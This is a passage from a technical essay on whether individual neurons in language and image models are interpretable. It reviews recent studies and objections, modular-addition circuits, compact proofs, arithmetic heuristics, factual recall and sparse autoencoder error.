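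Cammarata also has a new account of a neuron that responds to both cars and cats. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the neuron detects a V shape common to both. That would replace a list of two unrelated things with a single rule. Unlike the list, the rule predicts that the neuron also responds to V shapes that belong to neither cars nor cats.

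The retraining experiment is more informative because it changes the network and keeps most other things the same. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neuron in the last layer seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn. By Cammarata's count, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easily interpretable in the new version. Retraining with the original architecture still produces messy deep layers. So the early researchers were partly right about the network they studied. Cammarata attributes most of the mess to its architecture and thinks weak tools made it look worse.

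Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had coarser neurons, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. This does not fit the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron when they run out of neurons, which predicts that the small versions would have the strangest neurons.

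The evidence from AlexNet, an older image network, is less favourable to neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's most important neurons with its most important principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The principal components explained the network more completely, and people in a user study found them more interpretable. This result is equally compatible with Cammarata's view that older architectures produced messy neurons and with the view that neurons are a poor choice of unit. Running the same comparison on the retrained InceptionV1 would help to decide between them.

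### How one job grows into several

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what the essay calls *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron begins to detect new things that are related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated.

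Description length is a reason to treat such a neuron differently from an arbitrary mixture. At 13 bits per word, naming "do it yourself" from scratch takes 39 bits. If it is one of 16 obvious relatives of "diy", a reader who already has "diy" needs only 4 more bits. The neuron still responds to a list, but each entry takes few extra bits to describe because it is close to the one before.

An explanation still has to list all three triggers, though, because nobody who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would predict that it responds to "do it yourself". If the triggers were equally common and independent, an explanation that named only one would have a correlation of just 0.58 with the neuron's activation. A short explanation can therefore get a mediocre score even if the neuron is "clean" in Cammarata's sense.

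### Positive and negative activations

Cammarata's figures for language models count *poles*, meaning each sign of a neuron's activation, rather than whole neurons. This reflects a change in how models are built. GPT-2's neurons hardly ever go far below zero, so in 2023 there was only one sign worth explaining. Many newer models use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums of their inputs, a gate $g$ and a second sum $u$, and multiply them:

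$$a = \text{SiLU}(g) \times u, \qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

The activation can be large in either direction when $g$ is strongly positive and the gate is open, but it stays near zero when $g$ is strongly negative.

| Gate $g$ | Second sum $u$ | Activation $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7.9 |
| 4 | −2 | −7.9 |
| −4 | 2 | −0.14 |
| −4 | −2 | 0.14 |

The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream. The sign of $a$ determines whether this moves the stream along $w$ or in the opposite direction, so positive and negative activations can have quite different effects.

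The Gemma neuron that responds positively to negation and negatively to phrases like "it wasn't until 1817" has two functions, one for each sign of its activation. If the two kinds of text are rare, equally common and independent of each other, an explanation that covers only the positive side has a correlation of 0.71 with the whole activation. The same explanation can have a correlation of 1 with the positive part alone.

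Counting poles seems fair, and for gated neurons it is probably the closest match to what researchers did with GPT-2. But a percentage of poles is easy to misread as a percentage of neurons. If 90% of poles had a single function, independently of each other, then 81% of neurons would have a single function at each pole, and in many of those neurons the two functions would be unrelated.

### The Qwen3-32B audit

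Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

According to a footnote, the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation the auditor includes, on the layer, and on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. Including weak activations mostly adds related things. A neuron for Donald Trump, for instance, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump. In some smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted.

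Some of the errors make neurons look harder to explain than they are. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The auditing tool missed this because it used only the text before each activation.

Cammarata is somewhat against applying one standard to all neurons and prefers to trust each neuron's own range of activations. This approach is sensible for exploring a network, but it makes the 90% figure hard to check, because an auditor who can choose where a neuron's important activations begin can pick a threshold that makes the neuron look clean. One control is to audit random directions with the same freedom. In BERT, people found patterns about as often in random directions as in single coordinates.

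Experts in the DECODE study found a pattern in only about 55% of SAE features, compared with the 90% above. Much of that gap could come from a difference in effort, because the DECODE experts usually spent about a minute on a feature and couldn't test new text.

### Goodfire's measurements

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaces some of this judgment with measurement. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Its layers contain many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few experts.

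Tigges and colleagues describe three ways neurons could have proved unusable as units of analysis. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, so that only groups or directions would be meaningful. Neurons might take extreme values on a wide range of inputs that has no short description. Or descriptions of neurons might be too vague to predict when the neurons fire and how strongly.

To test the first possibility, the team removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass through the model, and the loss rose by 2.9%. If the initial loss were 2 nats per token, it would rise by 0.058, lowering the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6%. Most of the experts' activations can therefore be removed with little effect, at least for ordinary prediction.

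They also found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. An explanation that covers only those extremes leaves out about 94% of a neuron's activations. This would have been a serious fault in the older image classifier ResNet-50, where the strongest activations carried little of a neuron's total impact. If influence is more concentrated in the Qwen model, explaining strong activations is a more reasonable goal there.

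To find out how many roles a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then grouped these small circuits into *modes*. Texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The others had several important modes, but few enough to list. The team describes a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode, and accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

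This part of the study compares neurons with random directions, a control that is needed because of the BERT result. Finding few modes in a neuron is evidence for treating neurons as units only to the extent that random directions have more modes, or modes that are harder to describe.

For the third possibility, research agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions in English, which a judge model then used in several tests. When the alternative was random text, the judge predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. This is far better than the results for the 2023 explanations, but random text makes the test easy. If the judge is right 95% of the time on both activating and non-activating passages, and the neuron fires in one passage in 100, then only 16% of the passages the judge flags in ordinary text will activate the neuron. A description that is much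 too broad can also score well, because random passages rarely include near misses that fit the description but don't activate the neuron.

Simulation is a harder test, since the judge has to predict the activation token by token. The team removed a neuron's activation and measured how much of the resulting damage the simulated values could repair. In symbols, the recovered share is

$$\frac{D_{\text{removed}} - D_{\text{simulated}}}{D_{\text{removed}} - D_{\text{ceiling}}},$$

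where each $D$ is the damage to the model's predictions and $D_{\text{ceiling}}$ is what remains after the best repair that the test allows. The result was 73% for strong activations. The choice of denominator matters. If removing a neuron did 10 units of damage, of which at most 8 were repairable, a 73% recovery would repair 5.8 units, or 58% of the total. This is still an impressive result for a short description, and it is evidence about what the model uses, which correlation with activations is not.

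The agents could also write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. So the descriptions identify real triggers and apply beyond the text they were based on. But as with the SAE feature for "Hates" in film titles, extreme activations can't show whether a description omits other triggers.

Tigges and colleagues claim that the stronger a neuron's activation, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it. They do not claim that every neuron has a single meaning.

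### What a neuron adds to the model's output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the token "John", although it looks like a textbook case of polysemanticity if judged only by its inputs. The automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

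The neuron's sign makes it even easier to misread. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it works by adding $-w$. An explainer that looked for the largest positive activations would be using cases where the gate is closed and the least gets through.

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so if it combined "Korean" and "HTTP" in equal parts, the neuron would add both every time, whichever one was relevant to the text. The low rate is strong evidence that this kind of mixture is rare.

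The 1% is a share of cases, however, not the share of neurons that are polysemantic. A neuron can be polysemantic without ever adding two concepts at once, for example if it adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. A low figure also doesn't mean that the inputs are easy to describe. "Adds 'John'" describes a neuron's output in two words, but predicting when that neuron fires may take a list of people, books and software.

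Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that facts are spread over many neurons, mostly ones for related concepts.

A second article, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests whether the neurons are useful. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by the passages that activated them most strongly, their descriptions and their effects on the output. In detecting harmful text, the selected neurons mostly beat keyword and similarity searches but did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

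In 2023, by contrast, Huang and colleagues found that groups of GPT-2 XL neurons chosen by their explanations had little more effect than random groups on most tasks. The later selection used output vectors and a newer model, so the improvement can't be credited to better explanations alone. But the selection probably wouldn't have worked at all if it had been based on meaningless information.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect this result. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that networks near full capacity compress concepts into the residual stream but not into their neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites a method by Bushnaq and colleagues that breaks a network's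 weights into simple pieces. It finds fewer active pieces in the neuron layers than there are neurons. If the neurons held many overlapping concepts, we would expect more pieces than neurons.

### More neurons per token in larger models

Chris Potts of Stanford University said that Cammarata's essay amounts to little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' inner workings. Hilton may be right even if 90% of poles have one main function, because describing individual neurons falls far short of explaining what they compute together.

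The most detailed objection concerns sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Goodfire's sparsity figures all come from one model. The group, which writes as inneratom-ai, measured 23 open models, 17 of them *dense*, meaning that every neuron is available on every token. It counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to Goodfire's 2.9%.

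| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons a model needs falls with size in all four families, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But Gemma 3's total neuron count grows 36-fold, so the number needed still rises. With a 23-word description for each neuron, a full account of one token would take about 320,000 words in the smallest model and 6.6 million in the largest.

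Part of the rise may come from setting the allowed increase in loss at 2.9%. Larger models have a lower loss, so the same percentage gives them a stricter absolute limit. The count is worth repeating with a fixed absolute increase. Still, a 20-fold rise is large, and it is a good reason not to take "sparse" to mean "few".

The objection also affects Goodfire's own figure. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but they also kept all of a shared expert that runs on every token. Counting its neurons raises the share kept to about 18% of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

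None of this directly shows whether a single neuron has a short description. A model could use 286,000 neurons on a token even if every one of them were easy to describe. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so the count is not obviously a reason to switch from neurons to another unit. The group plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% claim.

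### Sorting by the router and the choice of text

A neuron inside an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. If an expert receives mostly dates, a neuron in it that responds to any capitalised word would look like a precise detector of months. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons look unusually selective when tested on their own tokens, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. Grouping the same tokens with k-means, a standard method that puts similar items together, made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent precision in those models comes from how the tokens are sorted.

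It isn't clear that this makes the descriptions wrong. When the model is running, the imaginary neuron fires only on months, because the router sends it nothing else. But the router causes part of that selectivity, so a complete description has to include the routing rule and count its length. The group hasn't run the check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. Routing can't explain the estimate for Qwen3-32B, which is a dense model.

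The objection about text applies to every result in this debate. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that a theory of a network is valuable for what it predicts in unfamiliar situations, since unexpected behaviour was the original reason for doing this research. The article lists the kinds of text on which the new descriptions should have to prove themselves:

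- patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself, such as a record of observations from a randomly generated environment
- nonsense made of random words and phrases
- tokens and sequences known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts, constitutions and other documents that developers emphasise in later training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

It also proposes that an explanation should help us predict what the model will do better than we could by reading the prompt. Many descriptions of neurons would probably not meet this standard. For example, knowing that a "Colorado" neuron is active on a passage about Colorado adds very little to what we could predict from the passage itself.

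The apparent themes of BERT's neurons changed with the collection of text, and so did the scores of individual SAE features, even though their average held steady. If Goodfire's neurons behave the same way, its averages could hold steady on different text even though many of the individual descriptions failed. Agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in the 10-billion-token collection, which partly addresses this concern. But that text tests each description only on the kind of text it describes, and a jailbreak might activate the neuron for a reason that no description mentions.

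### Four changes at once

Better explainers surely account for part of the new verdict. In 2023 GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) described every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B with a specially trained explainer of about the same size, whose descriptions matched a human expert's on automated measures. The agents of 2026 can also run experiments, trace circuits and look at outputs. To find out how much each change contributed, we need cases where the others stayed the same.

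| What changed | Comparison that isolates it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer | One description of a GPT-2 XL neuron, against the best of PRISM's five | 0.64 against 0.85, though five wrong descriptions reach 0.65 |
| The model | InceptionV1 with its old and new architecture | A messy last layer against one with 99–100% interpretable neurons |
| The unit | An explanation of one sign, scored on both signs and on one | A correlation of 0.71 against 1, for the idealised neuron above |
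| The standard | A neuron with three equal, related triggers | "One job with offshoots", yet 0.58 for an explanation that names one trigger |

The first row shows that some GPT-2 XL neurons could be described better than they were in 2023, so not all the low scores were due to the neurons themselves. This doesn't bring us close to 90%, partly because PRISM's score doesn't measure coverage.

The second row shows that changing an image model's architecture can change how describable its neurons are. Nobody has tested this in language models by training an old and a new architecture on the same text. Size alone probably isn't the cause, since Bills and colleagues found that explanation scores fell in larger models. Either the newer architectures reversed that trend, or the larger models of 2023 had more abstract neurons that GPT-4 failed to explain.

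The change of standard may be the largest of the four changes. In 2023, a one-sentence explanation had to predict a neuron's activations on both strongly activating and random excerpts. The later studies test whether a neuron has one main function, whether a description can distinguish the text that activates it from random text, or whether the neuron adds unrelated concepts at the same moment. These are reasonable tests, and most are easier to pass. The same facts can also support opposite labels. *NeuronScope*, from January 2026, sorts the texts that most strongly activate a neuron into separate modes and explains each one, much as Goodfire does with circuits, but it describes many neurons as polysemantic.

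Researchers could settle much of this by giving the 2026 agents a random sample of 400 neurons from GPT-2 XL and scoring the resulting descriptions by the 2023 method, alongside descriptions shuffled between neurons. The standard error of the share that passes would be at most 2.5 percentage points. If most of the neurons now scored well, the old verdict reflected the limits of the tools. If the average stayed near 0.15, those neurons were hard to describe in a sentence, and neurons in the newer models are easier.

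## Computation spread over many units

Researchers who trace how a network adds two numbers or recalls a fact usually find that many neurons contribute and that describing any one of them, however well, doesn't explain the behaviour. The behaviour may still have a short explanation, because hundreds of neurons that look meaningless individually can follow one rule together, as they seem to in modular addition. They can also follow hundreds of separate rules, as they seem to in ordinary arithmetic, or store a list that can't be shortened, as they seem to when the network recalls unrelated facts.

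### A short rule in opaque neurons

*Modular addition* works like addition on a clock face. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of these numbers.

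The neurons look impossible to explain individually. For example, suppose an idealised neuron's activation goes through 42 cycles as the first number runs from 0 to 112. If it responds most strongly to 10, its next strongest responses are to 45, 88, 80 and 53. These are the two nearest neighbours of 10 on either side in the neuron's cycle, because 42 × 35 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 113, which makes numbers 35 apart modulo 113 neighbours for this neuron. An explainer given only the list would probably call it noise.

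Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network adds angles:

1. The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the point $(\cos w_k a, \sin w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. It uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine the two points into the point for the sum, which lies at the angle $w_k(a+b)$. Its first coordinate is the product of the two first coordinates minus the product of the two second coordinates, and a similar formula gives its second coordinate.
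3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights turn this point into $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is right.
4. The network adds up the five results, and the answer with the highest total wins.

The network needs several frequencies because a single one barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. The table gives $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ at each frequency, with all five weighted equally for simplicity.

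| Answer | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Off by 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| Off by 8 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85% of the activation's variance. Replacing those 433 activations with the expressions raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change accuracy. Removing the ten directions that carry the five frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

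Choosing five frequencies out of 56 takes 22 bits, and assigning one of the five to each of the 433 neurons takes about 1,000 more. Specifying each neuron's position in the cycle takes a few more numbers per neuron. Explaining each neuron separately in 300 bits of English would take 130,000 bits, and the explanations would probably be worse. A short rule therefore explains nearly all the neurons, even though no single neuron explains the behaviour.

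The same network had no such rule during its first 1,400 passes through the data, when it memorised its training pairs. To predict which pairs a memorising network gets right, we need about 11,250 bits to specify which 30% it trained on. The circular algorithm formed over the next 8,000 passes, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low, and the network lost what it had memorised only after that. A researcher who looked only at the network's answers would have missed the short rule for most of the time it was forming.

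### Clocks, pizzas and a black box

Small changes in training can produce a different algorithm for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a clock with 59 hours, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at a constant value. The networks with ordinary attention used the algorithm above, which the paper calls the *Clock*, and those with constant attention used another, called the *Pizza*.

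The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. Their midpoint is

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big)\,\Big(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big),$$

so it lies on a line through the centre whose angle depends only on $a+b$. The network finds the answer by working out which slice of the circle the midpoint is in. As *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) points out, averaging is entirely linear, whereas the Clock has to multiply the coordinates of the two points.

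The Pizza works poorly when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. At frequency 1, two numbers 29 apart give the right answer a score of only 0.027, compared with 1 for the Clock. Networks compensate by using several circles at once. A Pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

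Both accounts left the layer of neurons as a black box. Researchers could state what went in and what came out, but they had checked the connection only by running every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how the neurons of a Pizza network get from the half angle $s = w_k(a+b)/2$ to the full one. Each neuron has a phase $\phi$ and computes $\max(0, \cos(s+\phi))$. Its effect on answer $c$ is proportional to $\cos(w_k c + 2\phi)$, so the phase of its output is twice the phase of its input. Adding up the neurons is then an approximation to an integral:

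$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max(0, \cos(s+\phi))\,\cos(w_k c + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to an approximation of the area under a curve, with roughly a hundred neurons for each frequency. A neuron's frequency, phase and width describe it completely. No explainer, however good, could find a single neuron that does the addition.

The pattern is common but not universal. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks that differed only in their random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input as in its output, and in another 27, fewer than ten neurons were exceptions. Within those 100 networks, every measure of the integral's error was below 10% in 82% of the cases they checked.

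### Compact proofs

An explanation of a whole network needs a test that covers the whole network. One option is to turn the explanation into a mathematical proof that the network's performance is at least a certain level, as Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. It is trivial to prove that a network's accuracy is at least 0. Running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but takes an enormous amount of computation. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high minimum accuracy with little computation.

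The proof has to assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. For example, if a component hardly matters according to the explanation, the proof sets it to the most harmful values it could take and checks whether the answer stays the same. Ordinary ablation tests are much less strict because they use average values.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their explanation is that the network gives more attention to larger numbers, then copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. If the largest number is 21 and we ignore all but the top two, 21 gets 77% of the attention when the second largest is 20, and 92% when it is 19.

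| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 0.999 | 1 billion |
| Treat the network's three paths separately | 34 million | 0.953 | 16,000 |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 0.702 | 8,000 |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | 2 million | 0.349 | 8,000 |

The *unexplained dimensions* are the numbers someone would still have to measure to predict the network's behaviour, assuming the explanation has the right structure. Proofs that used more of the explanation left fewer unexplained dimensions and took less computation, but guaranteed less. The guarantee was stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, even among proofs of the same length.

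The last two rows of the table show the risk of reading too much into a weak guarantee. The explanation, networks and amount of computation are about the same in both, but handling sums better doubled the proven figure. A proven figure, like the score of an English explanation, is only a lower bound, and a better proof may raise it.

The proof for the Pizza network shows the same gap. Yip and colleagues bounded the error of the integral without running the network on the pairs of inputs, using computation that grows with the number of neurons. The bound was 48% to 70% of the quantity being computed, depending on the frequency. Any bound below 100% means that the explanation accounts for at least part of that quantity, but the true errors were only 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues attributed the difference to their own incomplete understanding, since errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel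 and they could not efficiently calculate by how much.

Such cancellation may be a candidate for a phenomenon with no short explanation. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst possible combination of errors was large enough to make the guarantee useless. In practice the errors didn't combine that way. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such noise fails to build up. That is plausible, but it concerns why the noise is harmless, and the main algorithm remains as simple as before. They also suggest considering the typical case instead of the worst case, which might remove the problem without explaining any more of the noise.

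A short explanation can need a long proof, because description length is measured in bits and proof length in computation. For example, "the network adds the numbers and takes the remainder" is very short, but without an account of how the network does this, the only way to prove it is to run the network on every pair of numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi value compact proofs because these proofs test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, whatever method produced the explanation. So far, though, researchers have applied them to tiny networks with a known task.

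### Many narrow rules

Language models seem to do ordinary arithmetic less elegantly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues traced the neurons most important to a model's answers to simple sums. They found a "bag of heuristics", a set of neurons that each detect a narrow pattern in the numbers, such as a number within a certain range, and promote the answers that fit. The unordered combination of these heuristics accounted for most of the model's accuracy.

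For example, on 47 + 38, one neuron might promote every answer from 80 to 89 and another every answer ending in 5. Neither neuron alone determines the sum, but 85 is the only answer that both promote. If there were 1,000 such rules and each took 50 bits to write, the description would take 50,000 bits. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers below 1,000 would take about 11 million bits. The description would be long, but each rule would save far more than the 50 bits needed to write it.

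A much shorter description is that the model adds. This predicts the answer whenever the model gets the sum right, and no list of heuristics could do better on those sums. The heuristics are needed to predict which neurons activate and which sums the model gets wrong. A behaviour can therefore be described in a few words even when its mechanism takes tens of thousands of bits to describe, so anyone who calls arithmetic "irreducibly complex" has to specify whether they mean the behaviour or the mechanism.

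The list of rules may also be shorter than it looks. Before anyone noticed the circles, the neurons for modular addition could have been mistaken for a bag of heuristics too, with one neuron for 10, 45 and 88 and another for some other odd assortment. The difference became clear because all the lists came from the same few formulas. For ordinary arithmetic, researchers can predict most of the model's accuracy without assuming a common source like this, but nobody has shown that the rules lack one.

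### Facts that have to be listed

The best argument that some behaviours have no short description comes from factual recall. *Fact Finding*, a second study led by Nanda in 2023, examined how a language model retrieves the sport that an athlete plays. Despite a lot of effort, the team failed to break the lookup down into understandable steps. They argued that we should expect this when the facts are unrelated. A network that adds numbers uses the same intermediate results for thousands of sums, but if nothing about one athlete helps to predict another's sport, there are no shared intermediate results to find.

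A counting argument makes this precise. Suppose there are 1,500 athletes, each of whom plays one of three sports, and that the assignments are independent and equally likely. There are $3^{1500}$ possible lists, so picking out one of them takes

$$1{,}500 \times \log_2 3 \approx 2{,}380 \text{ bits}.$$

A few lists have shorter descriptions, such as the one where everybody plays baseball. But there are fewer than $2^{2367}$ descriptions shorter than 2,367 bits, so fewer than one list in 1,000 can have one that short. This is true in any description language chosen before seeing the list.

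The argument extends to explanations that are only partly right. If an explanation may get a fraction $e$ of the athletes wrong, information theory puts the minimum length per athlete at about

$$\log_2 3 - h(e) - e \text{ bits},$$

where $h$ is the entropy function from the example of the unit that fires on 1,000 tokens. Solving for $e$ gives the attainable score at each length.

| Length of the explanation | Best accuracy on a typical list |
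|---|---|
| 0 bits | 33% |
| 300 bits | 59% |
| 1,000 bits | 80% |
| 1,520 bits | 90% |
| 2,380 bits | 100% |

However good explainers become, a 300-bit explanation of a typical list of athletes and their sports cannot score 70%. For English explanations of real neurons, nobody can state a maximum attainable score below 1. The limit for the list depends on assuming that the facts are unrelated, and real facts are less so. If half the athletes play one sport, 30% another and 20% the third, that alone shortens the list to about 2,230 bits. Names also carry some information about where people come from, and so about which sports they are likely to play.

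Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but Shone and Dunlap found that most of these neurons are for related concepts. This is evidence against the idea that models recall facts through many meaningless neurons. It doesn't contradict the counting argument, because the list of neurons can be just as long when each one is interpretable.

Related concepts shorten the description only when several facts share them. Suppose each athlete belongs to one of 90 teams, and a team's sport, city and stadium together take 15 bits to state. Listing these separately for each of 1,500 athletes takes 22,500 bits. Listing each athlete's team takes about 9,740 bits, and a table of the teams takes another 1,350, for a total of about 11,090. The neurons for teams would be easy to describe and would roughly halve the length of the description, but somebody would still have to list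 each athlete's team. Measuring how much of this saving real models achieve would be more informative than arguing about whether facts are compressible in general.

An explanation can also be useful without reproducing the contents of the table, which are hard to shorten. "These layers look up the athlete's sport from the name" is short and can be used to make predictions, such as that disabling those layers will erase the answer.

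### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

For most behaviours of a large model, nobody knows a formula or has a counting argument. Researchers can still ask how many units are enough to produce the behaviour. They choose a set of units $C$, fix all the others at their average activations, and see how much of the behaviour survives. If $m(C)$ measures the behaviour with only $C$ working normally, $m(M)$ with the whole model and $m(\emptyset)$ with every unit fixed, then

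$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

*Completeness* uses the same formula but holds the units in $C$ at fixed values and lets the others run normally. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, which means that the circuit can do the task alone and the other units cannot.

Arora and colleagues searched for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". Here $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong forms of the verb. About 200 neurons, out of hundreds of thousands, came close to a perfect circuit.

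Circuits were about 100 times smaller when built from the neurons' own activations than from the coordinates of the layer's output, where the model has already mixed its neurons together. Many earlier studies had used the output coordinates. Researchers who looked only at those would have concluded that the computation was far more spread out than it is.

Still, describing 200 neurons at 300 bits each takes 60,000 bits, not counting how they are connected. When Arora and colleagues also selected connections, they needed about 100,000, or 10% of the candidates, to reach over 80% faithfulness. Just specifying which connections to keep would take up to 470,000 bits. The description could be much shorter if the connections followed a pattern, but a small number of neurons doesn't guarantee that they do.

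The circuit for a geography question better illustrates what a short account could look like. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. An automatic search returned 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing each group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states.

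A single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions in the set. But being able to change an answer doesn't make a neuron sufficient to produce it, and the other 234 neurons may do something that the six-group summary leaves out. So far, that summary fits only part of the circuit, and the description that fits most of it is a long list of neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways of grouping them. If good groups exist, a short description of the circuit will use them.

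### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Circuits made of SAE features also need an error term, which circuits made of neurons do not. An SAE reproduces a network's activations imperfectly, so an exact account has to add this term to the sum of the features. The error term has no description, even if the features have good ones, and leaving it out changes what the model does. In comparing SAE features with neurons, Arora and colleagues followed the usual practice of letting an SAE circuit include the error term as one of its units. Such a circuit can therefore be highly faithful while some of the computation runs through a part that nobody has explained.

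Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that a linear function of the original activations can predict about half of this remainder, the error vector, and over 90% of the variation in its size. Larger SAEs also mostly had high error on the same text as smaller ones. The error therefore has considerable structure, and at least part of it probably consists of features that the SAE hasn't learned.

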